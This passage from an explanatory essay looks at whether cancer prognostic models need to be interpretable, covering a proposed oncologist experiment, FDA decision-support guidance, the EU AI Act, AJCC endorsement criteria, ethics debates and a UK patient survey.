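- the printed formula with the patient's values filled in

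The calculator is important, because the formula might do better than the bare prediction just by showing the inputs. Each oncologist would decide whether to recommend chemotherapy for 16 patients. In 12 cases the prediction would be sound. In the other four it would contain a fault large enough to move the predicted benefit across the threshold for treatment:

| Fault | Example | What might reveal it |
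|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A 23 mm tumour entered as 2.3 mm | Any version that shows the inputs |
| Missing fact | Severe heart failure, which the formula ignores | A complete list of inputs |
| Wrong weight | More affected nodes lower the risk | The formula, and perhaps the SHAP chart |
| Wrong patients | A formula built only on women under 70, used for a woman of 85 | A note about the data, but none of the four versions |

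A panel of specialists with the full records would decide beforehand which recommendation was right. The researchers would report correct decisions separately for sound and faulty predictions, and how long each decision took. They could also ask a random half of the oncologists to make their own estimate first, since that seemed to help in the study with flats.

Suppose oncologists catch 30% of the faults with one version and 40% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 350 judgements of faulty cases for each version. They would need more because judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike. If the correlation between those judgements is 0.2 and each doctor sees four faulty cases, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. The study would then need about 140 oncologists for each version and 560 in all, not many more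 than the 457 clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues recruited.

The next step would be a trial with real patients, but it could not use relapse as its main outcome. In the earlier chemotherapy example, a model with an AUC 0.02 higher prevented one extra relapse per 1,000 women. If readability had an effect of that size, a trial would need about two million women in each arm to detect it. Hospitals could instead randomise their breast clinics to different versions of the tool and record how often doctors override it. Specialists who did not know which version a clinic had used could then judge whether the doctors' decisions were right in those cases and in a sample of cases where doctors followed the tool.

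## What do regulators and guideline panels require?

Neither American nor European regulators require a prognostic model to be interpretable. They want developers to tell doctors what goes into a model, which patients it was tested on and where it is likely to fail, which developers of black boxes can also do. Regulators sometimes treat readable formulas less strictly, mainly because these formulas tend to use ordinary clinical facts instead of images.

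### The American exemption for decision support

In American law, software for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a gene sequencer.
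2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion sounds like a demand for readable models, but at first the third was the bigger obstacle for prognostic tools. The FDA's 2022 guidance, which Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces, treated a risk score for a specific disease as a "specific" output, not a recommendation. On that reading, even the Nottingham index would probably have become a device once someone turned it into an app. The FDA was worried about automation bias, because a clinician who sees one answer may accept it more readily than one who has to choose from a list.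 (Other FDA policies exempted some low-risk software from enforcement, so the agency was not pursuing every online calculator.)

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. The agency still holds that software with a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. At a March town hall recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras confirmed that this policy can cover a single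 risk score.

One of the new examples, which is close to cancer prognosis, is a program that uses a patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA would not regulate this program. According to Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, it would fail the first two criteria if it also used medical images, or genomic data that are not well understood for that use.

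This leniency is less secure than the exemption. A program that fails the third criterion is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the rules without action by Congress.

### What a doctor must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built the model, what data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also flag problems in each patient's data, such as missing values. Much of this overlaps with the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline.

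The FDA now asks for less about the model's workings than it did in 2022. Its guidance then asked developers to summarise the "logic or methods" (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*). The 2026 version asks for a summary of the "general approach", which may include the logic or methods but doesn't have to. It also tells developers to avoid information overload, which is sensible given the experiments where people who saw a formula's weights were worse at spotting its mistakes. FDA staff say the recommendations have not fundamentally changed, and the agency still thinks it helps doctors to see how the logic applied to their patient, but the new wording seems easier for a complex model to satisfy.

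The guidance gives an example of a program that doesn't meet its criteria. The program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. They disclose its purpose, its users and a summary of its performance. But doctors can't tell which facts it takes from the medical record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

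A SHAP chart would help with the last of these problems and perhaps the first, but not with the validation data. A points score could fail for the same reason. If its developers published the points but nothing about the patients they studied, a doctor could add up the score correctly without knowing whether it suited the woman she was treating.

The FDA does not ask developers to prove that an explanation is faithful. Deoras said that even software based on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it enables independent review. The lack of a proof requirement is a weakness here, because a language model's stated reasons are often not faithful. The FDA says developers may need usability tests but makes no specific recommendations for them. Testing whether doctors understand an explanation also can't show that the explanation is true.

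### Three models under the American test

Suppose a developer offers a points score, a random forest with SHAP explanations and a test that analyses biopsy slides. The first two use the same clinical facts, such as age, tumour size and a pathologist's grade, and all three give doctors a five-year risk.

| Criterion | Points score | Random forest with SHAP | Image-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met | Not met |
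| 2. Medical information | Met | Met | Not met |
| 3. Recommendation, not a specific output | Not met, but probably not enforced | Not met, but probably not enforced | Not met |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met, if the developer describes the data and validation | Met on the same condition, and SHAP may help | Makes no difference |
| Likely result | FDA leaves it alone | FDA leaves it alone | Regulated as a device |

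The FDA treats the score and the forest the same because its rules depend more on the type of input than on the type of model. If software graded the slide and fed the grade into the Nottingham formula, the FDA would regulate that software, even though the formula would be just as readable. ArteraAI's prostate test, which analyzes slides, went through FDA review.

LORIS, the six-input immunotherapy formula, is a borderline case because it needs a count of the tumour's mutations. Software that analyses a genetic sequence fails the first criterion because the FDA treats the sequence as a pattern, but the FDA accepts some reported test results as medical information. A LORIS calculator might therefore qualify if the doctor types in the count, but not if it works out the count from the sequence. Even a simple calculator fails the third criterion if it gives its recommendations to patients instead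 of professionals.

The FDA doesn't check the accuracy of tools it doesn't regulate, so a well-documented formula with errors as large as PREDICT's in older Dutch women could reach American clinics without a review. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI software that counts as a device, covering marketing applications and later updates to the software. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

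### What the EU AI Act requires

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. European device law requires this for most software that informs treatment decisions, so most AI models for cancer prognosis should count as high-risk.

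Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and input data, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They need to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a developer can comply without an interpretable model.

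Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias. This is difficult, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. A hospital could formally satisfy the article by naming a doctor who may override the model, even if that doctor rarely notices when an override is needed.

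These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament also narrowed the definition of a safety component, but this should have little effect on prognostic calculators, which are usually devices in their own right.

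A readable formula may fall outside the EU AI Act. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some uses of long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression. It isn't clear whether the exclusion covers a Cox model like PREDICT, which statisticians fitted to data but anyone can run as a fixed equation. Medical device law would still apply to it.

### A patient's right to an explanation

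Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by some AI-based decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A prognostic model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on that list, so a patient whose oncologist used one could not normally invoke Article 86.

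Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement concerns the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

An older right in European data protection law lets a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right would not usually apply when a doctor weighs a model's estimate against other facts, because the doctor is making the decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient might argue the same about software whose output an oncologist always followed.

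In 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. It held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible, but that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A hospital could explain a black box's prediction this way by changing one input and running the model again. Printing PREDICT's equations for a patient would probably not satisfy the court.

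### A panel that endorsed individual models

The American Joint Committee on Cancer maintains the staging system that doctors use to describe how far a cancer has spread. In 2016 Michael Kattan and colleagues published the committee's criteria for endorsing models that estimate an individual patient's prognosis. The criteria consist of 13 requirements and three grounds for exclusion.

Most of the requirements concern evidence. The model must predict survival or death from the disease, and its developers must define each input well enough for someone else to use it. They must test the model on outside patients from a relevant period and setting, report its discrimination and calibration, and state which treatments the patients had. The committee rejects a model if the validation study had few events, if many patients had almost no follow-up, or if the authors don't report how much data was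 missing.

The only requirement close to readability is that developers either publish enough detail for others to implement the model, such as its equation, or give free access to it. A random forest on a free website could meet this requirement, but a commercial test with an unpublished algorithm would fail, however accurate it was.

Few models passed. For breast cancer, the committee endorsed two, Adjuvant! and PREDICT. In related reviews of tools for lung cancer and melanoma, Alyson Mahar and colleagues found that developers had often not tested their models on outside patients or reported calibration. Validation, rather than readability, therefore decided which models passed. However, most of the candidates were regressions or charts based on regressions, so readability could hardly have separated them, and the results don't show how the committee would have treated a good black box.

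The criteria also set no minimum for accuracy. A developer has to report calibration, but it doesn't have to be good. Adjuvant! passed even though it overestimated survival in Oxford.

The committee's staging rules for breast cancer also suggest that it does not require calculations doctors can repeat. Since the eighth edition of its manual, it has assigned some women with hormone-sensitive tumours and clear lymph nodes to the best prognostic stage if their Oncotype DX score is below 11. Their doctors can't recalculate that score, but women with such low scores had done very well without chemotherapy in a large trial.

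### Is explainability necessary at all?

Some ethicists think doctors should not use unexplainable AI even where the law permits it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications that argued about whether clinical AI needs to be explainable, leaving out those that merely asserted a view. They found no consensus and no trend over time. The debate's two figureheads were Alex John London, who puts accuracy first, and Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice).

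Blackman and Veerapen find the case against *autonomous* black boxes compelling, but not the case against all unexplainable tools. They point out that many arguments for explainability treat using such a tool as if it meant letting the tool decide or relying on it alone. An oncologist who sees a black-box estimate also has the pathology report, the scan and the patient's account.

Some of the publications use lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, to make the point London makes with aspirin. One reply is that the doctor knows the factors in her own decision to prescribe lithium, and might decide against it if the trials had included hardly anyone of her patient's age or ethnicity. That is a good reason to demand a description of the patients in a model's data, but not a readable formula. A doctor doesn't need to see a black box's weights to learn that it was never tested on women over 80.

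Blackman and Veerapen also compare AI with clinical guidelines to dispute the claim that doctors neglect their duty when they use a tool they can't explain. Few oncologists redo the analysis behind a guideline before they follow it. The comparison is imperfect because a guideline panel usually publishes its evidence and reasoning for other experts to check. They could check much less if a company published validation results but let no outsider run its model.

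The dispute about informed consent is over whether a patient must understand how a tool reached its result or only the likely benefits and harms of what her doctor proposes. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained AI results with idiopathic diseases, which doctors diagnose without knowing the cause. Patients routinely consent to treatment for such diseases.

By contrast, Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence in oncology* that opacity makes genuine oversight impossible, because a doctor who can't see the basis for a model's advice can only accept it unchecked or reject it. They recommend concept bottleneck models instead.

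Being able to correct a wrong concept is an advantage when a model analyses slides, but "impossible" is too strong, because a doctor can still check a black box's inputs, omissions and validation. Colliver and colleagues do identify a weakness in Blackman and Veerapen's position. The distinction between a tool that advises and one that decides holds only if doctors use their own judgement, and the experiments on automation bias show that they sometimes don't. Those experiments also give little reason to think an explanation would solve the problem.

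### What patients asked for

Colliver and colleagues base part of their argument on an online survey of 475 people in the UK, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. Only 3% completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased healthcare decisions, and 16% did not trust it at all. About a third were unsure about or unwilling to accept AI assistance in their diagnosis, and slightly more felt this way about their treatment.

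The survey also asked what would make AI more acceptable. The most common choice, at 84%, was an assurance that health professionals would stay involved, while 61% chose a clear explanation of how the AI works. Among those who described a worry in their own words, about a third asked for a human to remain in control.

The 84% figure is good evidence that these patients don't want software to replace their oncologist. It doesn't show which kind of model the oncologist should use, since a doctor can be just as involved when she consults PREDICT as when she orders a black-box test. Colliver and colleagues infer a need for interpretable models from patients' wish for human oversight, but they base that inference on their own argument about oversight, not on the survey.

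The 61% figure is more relevant, but "how AI works" could mean many things. A patient might be satisfied to hear that the software compares her tumour with those of thousands of earlier patients, and that it was right about most of them. Probably few of the people who ticked that box wanted to see a Cox equation. Colliver and colleagues also don't report any results on a choice between a more accurate model and a more readable one.

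Comfort with AI-assisted diagnosis was 32% among people who reported no understanding of AI and 93% among those who reported a good understanding. Colliver and colleagues suggest that acceptance may grow as people learn more, but people who already like AI are also more likely to read about it and use it. The oldest respondents were the most willing to accept AI-assisted diagnosis and the least likely to say they understood it well, so many patients evidently accept help from a system they can't explain.
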